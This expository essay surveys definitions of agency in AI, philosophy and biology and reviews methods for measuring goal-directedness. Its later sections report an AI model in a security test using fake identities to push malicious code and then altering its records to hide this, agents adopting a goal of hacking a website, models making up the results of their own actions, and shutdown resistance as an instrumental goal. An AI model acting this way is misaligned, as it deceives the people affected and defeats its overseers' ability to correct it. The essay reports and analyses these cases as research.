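Nwana required an agent to combine at least two of three attributes: autonomy, learning and cooperation. Collaborative agents emphasise autonomy and cooperation, while interface agents, which assist a user, emphasise autonomy and learning. Most expert systems, which are programs that apply a store of specialist knowledge, do not qualify as agents because they neither cooperate nor learn. Only a "smart" agent would do all three equally well, and none existed at the time.

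Nwana's types of agent differed mainly in emphasis, so a collaborative agent might also learn a little. Nwana also drew other distinctions, such as whether an agent can move around a network and whether it plans using an internal model or simply responds to its surroundings. The paper concluded that agents exist in "a truly multi-dimensional space".

Even so, Nwana reduced that space to a single list of seven types: collaborative, interface, mobile, information, reactive, hybrid and smart. Two reviewers objected that this mixed up what agents do with how they work. Nwana mostly disagreed, but admitted to trading accuracy for clarity. The reviewers had a point, because a program that travels between computers to gather news is both a mobile agent and an information agent. Its place on the list depends on which fact the researcher considers more important, whereas a profile can record both.

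### Different meanings of autonomy

Nearly all of these definitions include autonomy, but its meaning varies. For Wooldridge and Jennings, it mainly means the absence of direct intervention. Russell and Norvig knew of that usage but chose what they called a stronger one, in which autonomy is the degree to which a system relies on its own experience instead of its designer's knowledge.

They illustrate this with a clock whose owner flies from California to Australia. If the manufacturer had known the date of the trip and programmed the clock to adjust itself, the clock would show the right time, but the intelligence would belong to the manufacturer. Similarly, a chess program that looked up every move in a prepared table would have no autonomy, however well it played.

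A system can be autonomous in one of these senses and not the other. A thermostat can run all winter without anyone touching it, but it learns nothing. A program that needs human approval before every step could learn from each response, and so become more autonomous in Russell and Norvig's sense while still being closely supervised.

The same chapter describes a series of increasingly sophisticated designs, using an automated taxi as the example:

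1. A simple reflex agent follows fixed rules, such as braking when the car in front shows its brake lights.
2. An agent with internal state also remembers what it can no longer see, such as a car that was in the mirror a moment ago.
3. A goal-based agent predicts the results of its actions and picks a turn that leads to the passenger's destination.
4. A utility-based agent compares routes that all reach the destination, and can trade speed against safety or cost.

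Later editions of the textbook add learning agents, which use feedback on their performance to change how they choose actions. A designer can add learning to any of the other four types, so it isn't simply a fifth step in the series. The series also doesn't measure autonomy. A utility-based taxi that relied entirely on its designer's knowledge would belong to the most sophisticated of the four types but have no autonomy in Russell and Norvig's sense. This is a good argument for scoring planning and autonomy separately.

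Cristiano Castelfranchi, a cognitive scientist whose work Wooldridge and Jennings cited for their definition, offered a way to distinguish these meanings in a commentary for *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy* (Duch, Tan and Franklin, 2012). He argued that autonomy is a relation, because a system is autonomous from something and with respect to something. It may be autonomous from its physical environment, if outside stimuli do not simply dictate its behaviour, or from other agents that could influence or control it. It may also be able to plan for itself but lack permission to act.

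Castelfranchi emphasized goal autonomy, which means acting on one's own motives instead of carrying out orders. Castelfranchi (2011) contrasts this motivational autonomy with executive autonomy, which is freedom only in how to carry out a task. He also identified autonomy in believing, which requires independent sources of information.

A program that books business trips has considerable executive autonomy if it may choose any flight without approval. If it gets all its prices from one website, it has little autonomy in believing, and it has no goal autonomy because it never decides that anyone should travel. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004) observe in *Founding Autonomy* that joining an organisation can both reduce and increase autonomy. An employer's travel policy would limit the program's choices, while access to the company's accounts would let it do more. Scales of automation from human-factors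 research, which grade how people and machines divide a job, cover only some of these aspects of autonomy.

### Levels of abstraction

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, the philosophers Floridi and Sanders (2004) made the observer's role explicit. They argued that whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction, which is the set of features someone chooses to observe. Their criteria at a given level were interactivity (responding to a stimulus by changing state), autonomy (the ability to change state without a stimulus), and adaptability (the ability to change the rules by which its state changes).

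Floridi and Sanders's "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" proposes a concept of moral agency that does not require free will, mental states or responsibility. An observer sets a threshold on the features chosen for observation, and an agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. A critic could reply that this is a test of acceptable behaviour and that a moral agent needs something more. The paper's three criteria for agency (interactivity, autonomy and adaptability) can be used without settling that dispute.

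### A thermostat and a spam filter

A basic thermostat turns the heating on when a room gets too cold and off when it gets warm enough. Suppose a spam filter checks each incoming email, moves suspected spam to a junk folder, and retrains itself every night on its users' corrections. The early definitions give mixed results on whether the filter is more of an agent than the thermostat, though most people would probably say it is.

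| Scheme | Thermostat | Spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| Wooldridge and Jennings, weak notion | Autonomous and reactive | Autonomous and reactive; arguably social |
| Franklin and Graesser | An agent | An agent that learns, if its sorting affects its later input |
| Floridi and Sanders | Interactive | Interactive, autonomous and adaptable to a user, but only interactive to a programmer |

The two systems are almost equal under the weak notion of agency. Both run without direct intervention and respond promptly, but neither takes the initiative. The filter has some social ability only if a user's click on "not spam" counts as communication. The most obvious difference between them is learning, which is not one of the four properties.

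Franklin and Graesser's definition fits the thermostat more easily than the filter. Heating the room changes the temperature the thermostat senses next, whereas moving one email to a junk folder does not change the next email to arrive. The filter still qualifies because users rarely correct mistakes in a folder they never open, so its decisions affect which corrections it receives. A filter with a fixed list of banned words would probably not meet the definition, just as the payroll program does not.

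The thermostat also shows an inconsistency in their scheme. They say that every agent is goal-oriented, which their table defines as not simply acting in response to the environment, but a thermostat only responds to its environment.

For Floridi and Sanders, the filter's rating depends on how much the observer can see. A user who sees only the mail folders finds that the filter has changed overnight, with no new email to prompt it, and now sorts similar messages differently, so it appears autonomous and adaptable. A programmer can also see the timer that starts the retraining and the procedure that carries it out. At that level, the change has a stimulus and follows a fixed rule.

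This matters for responsibility as well as classification. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) applies the same method to programs that modify themselves. It separates the user's view from the designer's and asks whether such a program could ever become so autonomous that its designer was no longer responsible for it. A user's surprise at what the filter does is poor evidence that its designer could not have foreseen it.

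### What later sets kept, dropped and added

All five main modern sets of dimensions keep some form of autonomy and goals. Autonomy in these sets mostly means independence from people, as it did for Wooldridge and Jennings, rather than independence from the designer's knowledge. Bent kept learning as a separate dimension and turned Franklin and Graesser's temporal continuity into the more demanding temporal coherence. In testing, Lassiter and Bent still sort agent designs into deliberative, reactive and hybrid, as researchers did in the 1990s.

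The five main sets no longer include social ability, although Presgraves's scale includes social agency. One likely reason is that language models can already converse with people and other programs, so communication no longer distinguishes agents from ordinary chatbots. But agents still differ in how well they negotiate or cooperate, and a profile without a social dimension may miss these differences. Pro-activeness has also become less prominent. For example, Shavit and colleagues' set does not require self-motivation.

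The main additions are impact and generality, though neither was entirely new. Franklin and Graesser suggested classifying agents by the range and effectiveness of their actions, and Nwana listed versatility as a secondary attribute. They did not develop these suggestions into a scale, probably because they were trying to sort software, not to decide which systems needed regulation.

The thermostat shows why impact matters for that purpose. If it controlled the cooling of a chemical plant instead of the heating in a living room, its ratings in the table above would stay the same, but its efficacy on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale could rise because more would be at stake.

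## Degrees of agency in living things and what carries over to machines

The thermostat problem also arises in the philosophy of biology. A person walking to a restaurant is acting, but it is not obvious whether a bacterium swimming towards sugar is too. Some philosophers apply a strict test for agency, which bacteria pass and today's language models arguably fail. Others think agency comes in degrees or in several grades.

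### Three conditions for minimal agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, reviewed definitions from AI, robotics and biology, including those by Russell and Norvig and by Franklin and Graesser. They objected that most of these rely on words such as "action" and "goal" without explaining them. They proposed three conditions, each necessary and together sufficient:

- Individuality means that the system marks itself off from its environment, so that no observer has to decide where it ends.
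- Interactional asymmetry means that the system is an active source of its interaction with the environment, at least some of the time.
- Normativity means that the system regulates this interaction according to norms that arise from its own organisation, so it can succeed or fail by its own standard.

Their clearest example is a bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient, a region where the concentration of sugar rises steadily in one direction. The bacterium swims straight for a while, tumbles into a random new direction, and swims again. Its straight runs last longer when the concentration is rising, so on average it moves towards the sugar.

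The bacterium meets all three conditions. Its metabolism produces its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from the water. It drives its own movement. It also needs food to keep rebuilding itself, so sugar is good for it and poison is bad, regardless of what an observer thinks. Barandiaran and colleagues compared it with four cases that don't meet all three conditions.

| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity |
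|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the cell benefits |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Asymmetry was the hardest condition to define. An agent could be whatever supplies the energy for a movement, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Statistics about which changes come first don't settle the matter either, because a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it look almost the same for most of the way down. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore defined asymmetry as the ability to change the terms of the interaction:

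dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S), for a limited time, where p is part of Q.

S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions that govern how they affect each other. The first two equations treat the system and its environment alike. In the third, the system can change some of those conditions, which the environment typically cannot do. When the diver jumps, a few muscle movements replace solid ground with free fall, and gravity produces the rest of the motion. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often decides whether to call something a condition or an ordinary variable. Whether a system counts as an agent therefore still depends partly on the observer.

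Most machines do not meet the normativity condition, which requires that a system can succeed or fail by a standard of its own. A bacterium meets it because it can fail to find food. A planet does not, since it has no way to fail to obey the law of gravity. A thermostat can fail, but only by a standard its owner chose. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that a system which only optimises a function fixed from outside is not a model of agency.

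They do not require an agent to be alive. Their full definition requires a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if isolated. The system must also regulate its interaction with the environment in ways that help maintain the network. Metabolism fits this description, but they think a set of habits that sustain one another might too. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, traces such organisation from self-maintaining protocells, the simplest precursors of living cells, to human autonomy.

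### Accounts that admit degrees

The philosopher Tyler Burge (2009), in *Primitive agency and natural norms*, also finds agency in single cells, but treats it as the lowest of several grades. A paramecium swims by coordinating the beating of tiny hairs on its surface. Burge counts this as primitive agency, although the paramecium has no beliefs or intentions. On his account, the behaviour must come from the whole organism's central capacities for behaviour and not from one of its parts, so eating can be an action while digestion is not. More sophisticated animals also act on what they perceive, and people can act for reasons. It is hard to say, however, which capacities are central in a cell with no nervous system.

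Daniel Dennett ranked creatures by how they find out which behaviour works. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Towers and Trees*, describes the four levels, which Dennett set out in two books in the 1990s:

1. Darwinian creatures adapt only through mutation and natural selection, so a bad design dies out.
2. Skinnerian creatures also learn by trial and error during their lives.
3. Popperian creatures can try out an action in their heads first and discard it if it seems likely to go badly.
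4. Gregorian creatures also think with tools they get from their society, especially language.

Dennett meant his categories of creatures as oversimplifications. They suit animals better than machines, because a machine can have a higher ability without the ones below it. For example, a chess program may compare millions of possible moves before choosing one, as a Popperian creature would, but learn nothing from the games it loses.

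The philosopher of biology Samir Okasha distinguishes three contexts in which biologists attribute goals to organisms, including an older debate about why living things seem goal-directed at all and research on whether animals are capable of goal-directed behaviour. In the 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha argued that biologists may treat an organism as an agent pursuing a goal only if it has unity of purpose, meaning that its evolved traits work towards the same overall goal. Unity of purpose can break down, as when some genes spread by disabling sperm that do not carry them, even though this makes the animal less fertile. Since such conflicts can be minor or severe, unity of purpose is plausibly a matter of degree.

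The biologist Michael Levin compares systems by the size of the largest goals they can pursue, measured in space and time. A bacterium responds to the sugar around it over a short period, while a person may work for something that will happen on another continent after their death. Levin applies the same scale to cells, tissues, animals and machines. However, a system can have a large goal but little ability to reach it, and an observer has to establish which goal the system is really pursuing before measuring that goal's size.

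These accounts grade different things, so they may rank organisms differently. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) respond by separating four conditions. Autonomy is a system's ability to regenerate the structures that keep it going. Goal-directedness is its tendency to maintain the conditions it needs to survive. Agency adds anticipation, so the system adjusts how it interacts with its environment based on what may happen. Open-endedness is the system's ability to change what it can sense and do in future, and what it will need.

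On this view, a system can be autonomous and goal-directed without yet being an agent, but agency does not have to appear all at once. López-Díaz and Gershenson arrange types of organisation in a partial order, in which some types rank above others but some pairs cannot be ranked. The agentic profiles of AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 also cannot be ranked against each other.

### Persistence and plasticity

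The biologist Daniel McShea tried to study goal-directed systems without first defining them. In McShea's account, such a system moves within a larger field that guides it, as a chemical gradient guides a bacterium or a wall guides someone feeling for a light switch in the dark. These systems typically show persistence, the tendency to return to a path towards the goal after a disturbance, and plasticity, the tendency to find such a path from different starting points. A homing torpedo is persistent if it turns back towards its target ship after a pod of whales diverts it, and plastic if it can reach the ship from either the south or the west.

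Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, turned these properties into numbers. Persistence is

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R),

where N is the number of moves, G is the number that bring the system closer to its goal, and R is the share that would do so by chance. The formula has the same form as Cohen's kappa. A system that always moves closer scores 1, and one that moves at random scores about 0. Plasticity is Q = 1/S, where S is the average extra distance a system travels for each extra unit of distance between its starting point and the goal. A system that always takes the shortest route scores 1.

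They first applied the measures to existing recordings of the bacterium *E. coli* in a narrow channel, where the concentration of an attractive chemical rose steadily towards one end. In one stretch, 14,510 of 27,803 half-second moves (52.2%) went towards the higher concentration, compared with 50% by chance, so persistence was only 0.044. Most other stretches gave similar values. Plasticity was 0.714 for one finishing line and 0.502 for another, nearer the high-concentration end.

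In the second experiment, one person searched for a heat source hidden under a metal plate by moving a finger along the lines of a grid. The person repeated the search 40 times with the source in different places. When the finger was three to four grid units from the source, 85 of 120 moves (71%) brought it closer, compared with about 44% expected by chance, so persistence was 0.48. Persistence was generally lower further out, where the person usually could not feel the heat. Plasticity was 0.176.

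The bacteria scored higher than the person on plasticity and lower on persistence, but these scores are weak evidence of how the two species differ. Lee and McShea warn against the comparison because the tasks were so different. The scoring also differed. They measured the person's starting distance in a straight line but counted steps along the grid, so even a perfect search could score below 1. For example, a source three units across and four units up is five units away but takes seven steps to reach. For the bacteria, they counted only those that reached the finishing line.

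Lee and McShea also cite these results as evidence that persistence and plasticity are partly independent. The results come from very different tasks, so Lee and McShea's thought experiment about two people heading for a goal is more convincing. One person zigzags so finely that nearly every step brings them slightly closer to the goal, but the route is very long. The other mostly shuffles about randomly, then occasionally makes a long, direct move towards the goal. The first has high persistence and low plasticity, and the second has the reverse.

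The measures cannot show whether something is goal-directed. A ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl would score well, though few people would say it has a goal. Lee and McShea accept this limit and set no cut-off. López-Díaz and Gershenson object similarly to definitions based on stability alone, since a flame, a hurricane and a thermostat can all behave in stable or recurring ways.

In the bacterial experiment, *E. coli* measurably pursued a chemical that attracts them but that they cannot use as food. By a strict reading of Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, the bacteria were not agents in relation to that chemical, because swimming towards it did not help to maintain them. A defender of the definition could reply that the same mechanism usually leads bacteria to food. Either way, the experiment matters for machines because it shows that researchers can measure a system's pursuit of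 a goal without showing that the pursuit serves the system's survival.

The measures should therefore work for some machines. Lee and McShea suggest comparing successive generations of floor-sweeping robots. A language model writing a report would be much harder to score, because a researcher would have to define how far each draft was from the goal.

### The case against language models as agents

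*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies the three conditions to language models and concludes that they are not agents. Language models fail the individuality condition because people build and maintain them, and nothing a model writes keeps it in existence. It is even unclear what the individual would be, since the candidates include the text, the mathematical operations that process it and the hardware.

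Language models fail on normativity because their standards come from outside. Engineers train a model with a loss function, a formula that scores its errors, and the model does not decay if it answers badly. As evidence, Barandiaran and Almendros say that models do not notice their mistakes unless someone prompts them to look. That evidence is now weaker, because reasoning models often correct themselves partway through an answer, and Claude Code can run tests and fix whatever breaks. The main argument still holds, since it depends on where a standard comes from rather than how well the system meets it, and the tests still reflect what a user wants.

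Whether language models meet the asymmetry condition is less clear. A chatbot waits for a prompt, but each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next word. A scaffold with memory, planning and tools gives the model more influence over what happens next. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a language model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to pursue his aims. They accept that scaffolds increase asymmetry, so at least one of the three conditions seems to come in degrees.

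They also acknowledge that their conclusion depends on their theory of the mind. A rival theory holds that thinking consists of processing representations of the world, and on that theory language models can easily count as agents.

*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) makes the stronger claim that only organisms can be agents and that agency is not a form of computation. The paper argues that an organism lives in a "large world", full of ambiguous cues and situations it has never met, so it has to work out what is relevant before it can solve a problem. What is relevant depends on its goals, and it has goals of its own because it must keep rebuilding itself to stay alive. On this account, an algorithm never faces the problem of relevance because it operates in a "small world" of symbols and rules defined in advance. The paper therefore draws a sharp line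 between living things and machines. A related paper, *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023), argues that artificial agents are not proper agents and never will be.

The argument about small worlds is the weakest step. A user can ask a coding agent why a website is slow without saying which of its thousands of files matter, and the agent may well find the right one. Jaeger and colleagues allow that rules can define a problem implicitly, so they could reply that training had supplied the relevant distinctions. But if every success is treated as implicit definition, no performance could count against their claim. Their point about goals is stronger because it does not depend on what algorithms fail to do.

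Philosophers who agree about goals still disagree about whether a machine could have goals of its own. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that there could be agents that are not alive. López-Díaz and Gershenson say that a conventional machine gets its purpose from a user or designer, but they do not think this alone separates every organism from every possible machine.

### Whether the threshold matters for risk

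Researchers who grade AI systems can reply that they are measuring something other than biological agency. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat biological agency as a separate subject, along with the agency of groups and of people who act together. A system can work unsupervised or change its environment even if it doesn't produce its own parts. Barandiaran and Almendros reserve "action" for agents and "operation" for machines, but use "task" for what either can carry out. A critic who rejects the word "agent" could therefore still accept a profile as a description of how a system performs tasks.

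Researchers disagree about whether agency has a threshold below which a system has none. If Barandiaran and colleagues are right that it does, a language model's profile records real abilities but not degrees of agency. Agency could still vary in degree above the threshold, and they say that normativity can be stronger or weaker. McShea and Babcock are more suspicious of sharp lines, and argue that certain dichotomies have distorted the debate about purpose in nature. The question matters most to someone who wants to know whether an AI system could act for its own sake.

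These tests of agency don't measure how dangerous a system is. A bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient passes all three and threatens almost nobody. Fourie describes a security test of Mythos 5, an unreleased Anthropic model, by the UK's AI Security Institute. The model researched the people who maintained a piece of software, created several fake identities, and tried to trick one of the maintainers into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Mythos 5 would probably fail the tests of individuality and normativity, but the code could still have harmed anyone who installed it.

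Barandiaran and Almendros do not treat their conclusion as reassuring. They criticise people who dismiss language models as simple statistical machines and who therefore think most of the danger comes from hype.

Self-maintenance could still matter for some risks. A machine that had to maintain itself would have a reason to resist being switched off, whatever its users wanted. But a system without that need might also resist, because it cannot finish an assigned task while switched off. Fourie calls such aims instrumental goals, which nobody programmed but which help a system achieve the goals it was given. Safety researchers therefore have reason to test for resistance to shutdown even in systems that fail all three conditions.

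## Goal-directedness and how it is measured

Goal-directedness is the degree to which the pursuit of some objective explains a system's behaviour. A system would resist shutdown for the sake of a task only if it were pursuing that task. Goal-directedness differs from competence, since a beginner at chess may try as hard to win as a grandmaster does. Lassiter and Bent define goal-directed behaviour as the ability to form, understand and achieve objectives, so by their definition the beginner would be less goal-directed for losing.

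Giving a system a goal does not make it goal-directed. For example, a language model asked for a carefully checked report may barely check it. A goal-directed system's goal also need not be good or come from a person. *Math for AI safety* (2026) recounts that in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face after another AI agent supplied it.

Researchers therefore can't measure goal-directedness by reading a system's instructions or counting its successes. Persistence and plasticity, which Lee and McShea measured in bacteria, describe how a system approaches a goal that the researcher has already chosen. With the measures below, researchers also test whether having that goal explains the behaviour better than some alternative would.

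### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished several ways of predicting what a system will do. An observer taking the physical stance uses the laws of physics and the system's construction. An observer taking the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs and desires. On this view, a system has goals to the extent that ascribing them helps to predict its behaviour.

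*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. "It wants to reach the ground" explains a falling stone poorly because it doesn't account for the curve of the stone's path, which Newtonian physics predicts. A thermostat is a borderline case because "start heating when the room is too cold" and "keep the room close to the set temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network, which proposes moves, is a strong case for the intentional stance because a mechanical description would be mostly a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

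This makes goal-directedness a matter of degree, because one description can be slightly or much more useful than another. A system's degree of goal-directedness also depends partly on the observer, as does the result of Wooldridge and Jennings's test for agents.

### Agent or device

Orseau and colleagues turned the two stances into competing statistical explanations. A "device" follows a rule that links inputs directly to outputs, while an "agent" chooses outputs that serve some goal. If an observer starts by considering the two equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

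P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

M_g is the probability of the observed actions averaged over all the agents considered, and M_d is the same average for devices. Both averages allow for occasional mistakes.

In the experiments, a triangle moved around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible agent had the goal of reaching one of the balloons. Each possible device moved according to what was directly in front of it and the direction of its last move.

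In one trial, the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon. The negative logarithm of the probability of its moves was 18.16 under the device explanation and 11.31 under the agent explanation, a difference of 6.85. The moves were therefore e^6.85, or about 940, times more likely under the agent explanation, and the probability that the triangle was an agent was about 99.9%. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, or simply turned whenever it met a wall, the device explanation was just as clearly the more probable one.

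The probability that a system is an agent differs from its degree of goal-directedness. In another trial, the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when it could have taken 36. It pursued its goal less efficiently than the triangle that went straight to its target, but the longer trip gave the observer more evidence, so the odds in favour of an agent were much higher, at nearly 100,000 to 1.

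Whether a system looks like an agent or a device also depends on which explanations the observer considers. One triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. It looked like a device when the observer assumed that agents could have only one goal, but like an agent when the observer allowed for a change of goal. The observer assigned a 92% probability of being a device to a triangle that moved at random, although neither explanation predicted its moves well. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small grid worlds.

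### Adapting to different consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) warned that Orseau and colleagues' method, which considers only what a system actually does, might mistake a rock for an agent if the rock happened to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The paper proposed that agents are systems that would adapt their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions affected the world differently. A company that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, whereas the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

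They illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

compared with 0.30 if it chooses left. Now suppose an experimenter moves the cheese to the left in 90% of trials, and lets the mouse learn this through practice. The two chances swap, so a mouse that is after the cheese will start choosing left. It should also switch if the cheese stays put but the ice starts carrying it the wrong way 75% of the time. A mouse that keeps choosing right in both cases was probably not choosing right because of the cheese.

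By this test, a thermostat is not an agent. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning, where the training process adapts to a changed environment but the finished policy generally doesn't, because it no longer learns.

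That verdict is less clear for language models. Their internal settings are usually fixed after training, but many can still respond to new information in a prompt. If a user tells a coding agent that the "save" command now deletes files, the agent will probably stop using it. It would then pass the test for this change but might fail it for changes nobody tells it about.

Kenton and colleagues' test gives only a yes-or-no answer. It also requires the researcher to label some variables in a causal model as "mechanisms", meaning the rules for how other variables depend on one another. A later paper, which shares two authors with theirs, points out that the same mouse can count as an agent or not depending on whether the researcher adds these labels.

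### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

That later paper, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposes a graded score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. The score is the amount by which a goal improves on random guessing as a prediction of what a system does. The calculation has four steps:

1. The researcher picks the decisions to study and a candidate goal, in the form of a utility function U that scores outcomes.
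2. For each level of success that is possible, the researcher finds the most random policy that achieves it. Entropy is a measure of randomness, and using the most random policy avoids assuming anything about the system except how well it does.
3. The researcher selects whichever of these policies best predicts the system's actual choices.
4. The researcher subtracts the predictive accuracy of a uniform policy, which gives every option the same probability.

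As a formula,

MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ ( log₂ π′(D | Pa) − log₂ (1/n) ) ].

π is the system's actual policy, and the maximum is over the policies π′ from the second step. D is a decision, Pa is the information the system has when it makes that decision, and n is the number of options. The sum covers every decision, and E_π is the average over what the system does under π. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, but using base 2 gives the answer in bits.

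The simplest case has one decision and two actions. Cheese appears to the left or right of a mouse with equal probability, and the mouse can see where it is. The mouse moves towards the cheese with probability p. The most random policies for this goal are those that move towards the cheese with some fixed probability, and the best predictor among them is naturally the one that uses p itself. The uniform policy gives each action a probability of ½, so subtracting its log₂ adds 1. The score is therefore

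MEG = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

| Probability of moving towards the cheese | Calculation | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + 0 + 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 − 0.137 − 0.332 | about 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 − 0.332 − 0.137 | about 0.53 |

One mistake in ten nearly halves the score. The last row may seem odd, because a mouse that avoids the cheese 90% of the time scores as high as one that approaches it 90% of the time. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that neither pattern is likely to be an accident. They add that a researcher could make the score negative when a system does worse than chance.

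A system can be perfectly predictable and still score 0 for goal-directedness, like a mouse that always turns right and so finds the cheese only half the time. A system also scores 0 for any goal that its decisions cannot affect. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, which matters because the units of utility are arbitrary.

The maximum score rises with the number of decisions. A mouse with a 90% chance of going the right way in each of two separate trials scores about 1.06 bits, slightly more than the 1 bit for a mouse that makes a single perfect choice. The total is best understood as the amount of evidence that a system is pursuing the goal. To compare how consistently two systems pursue their goals, a researcher could divide each score by its maximum, which gives 0.53 for the first mouse and 1 for the second.

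MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated world of 40 squares, where a program had to walk past a cliff to reach a goal while wind sometimes blew it towards the edge. As they raised the rate of random moves from 10% to 50%, the score for the intended goal fell from 2.4 to 0.2. They used natural logarithms, so each unit is about 1.44 bits.

They also made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to three, and the score of a program that played perfectly fell from 37.8 to 16.8. Reaching a larger target is weaker evidence that a program is trying to reach it, since more policies would do so by luck. But when an algorithm searched for the goal that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the program always headed for the nearest part of the target and so looked strongly directed at those few squares.

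With a one-square target, the search found a score of only 34.3, although the intended goal scored 37.8. MacDermott and colleagues accept that their algorithm may miss the best explanation and so gives only a lower bound. They also expect that calculating MEG may be impractical for much larger problems.

### Language models and unused ability

MEG does not separate effort from ability. A mouse that wants the cheese but can barely smell it would make many wrong turns and get a low score. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to correct for this by measuring how far a model uses the abilities it has. Their formula is

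GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full ability − random performance).

A model that does as well as its abilities allow scores 1, even if it doesn't solve the task perfectly, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. A score above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated its abilities.

The tasks involved three to five imaginary blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure each block any number of times, but each reading had a typical error of 10% of the block's height. For a 9 cm block, averaging nine readings reduces the typical error from about 0.9 cm to about 0.3 cm.

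To estimate performance at full ability, Everitt and colleagues first asked the model only to measure one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated the tower task 10,000 times. In each simulation they added errors of this size to the true heights, picked the two blocks that seemed tallest, and recorded the tower's true height. Suppose the simulated towers average 16.8 cm, towers built from random pairs average 15 cm, and the model's real towers average 16.2 cm. The model's goal-directedness is then (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15), or about 0.67.

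The other three tasks used the same method:

- In a reasoning task, the model knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible. The separate tests covered listing the possible arrangements, working out their heights and choosing the best.
- In a planning task, it also had to build the towers. One action in five, on average, went wrong at random, and extracts from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted the work.
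- A combined task added the need to measure the blocks first.

Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times for each task and number of blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, and even they seemed to fall slightly short when they had to take measurements, though the difference was within the margin of error.

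The missing effort was visible in the measurements. Every model took significantly fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several readings of each, and then built suboptimal towers without taking any more.

Everitt and colleagues checked whether the models coped badly with longer conversations. They led the Gemini models through the same subtasks one by one in a single long conversation, and the models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it fell well short of what its abilities allowed.

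The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Apart from the Gemini models, the order was also similar when the researchers repeatedly knocked down a tower and measured how much each model rebuilt. This suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model, at least when it is stacking blocks.

A low score may not mean that a model is weakly goal-directed in general. Developers may have trained these models to give short answers and finish quickly, so a model that stops measuring early could be consistently pursuing those goals at the expense of the user's. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and say they measured only how far models pursue the goal in the prompt. The method also assumes that a model can combine the subtasks, since an inability to do so would look like a lack of effort.

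The results are also from March and April 2025. Everitt and colleagues left out "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, because they often made up the results of their own actions. Today's agents can work through much longer tasks, so these scores are a poor guide to how far current models fall short.

### Goals and mistaken beliefs

A system can also pursue a goal sensibly while acting on a false belief. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) gives the example of a mouse in a maze with no cheese. The mouse can't get cheese whatever it does, so MEG scores it 0 whether it searches every corner or wanders about. An observer who knew that the mouse believed there was cheese would describe the search differently.

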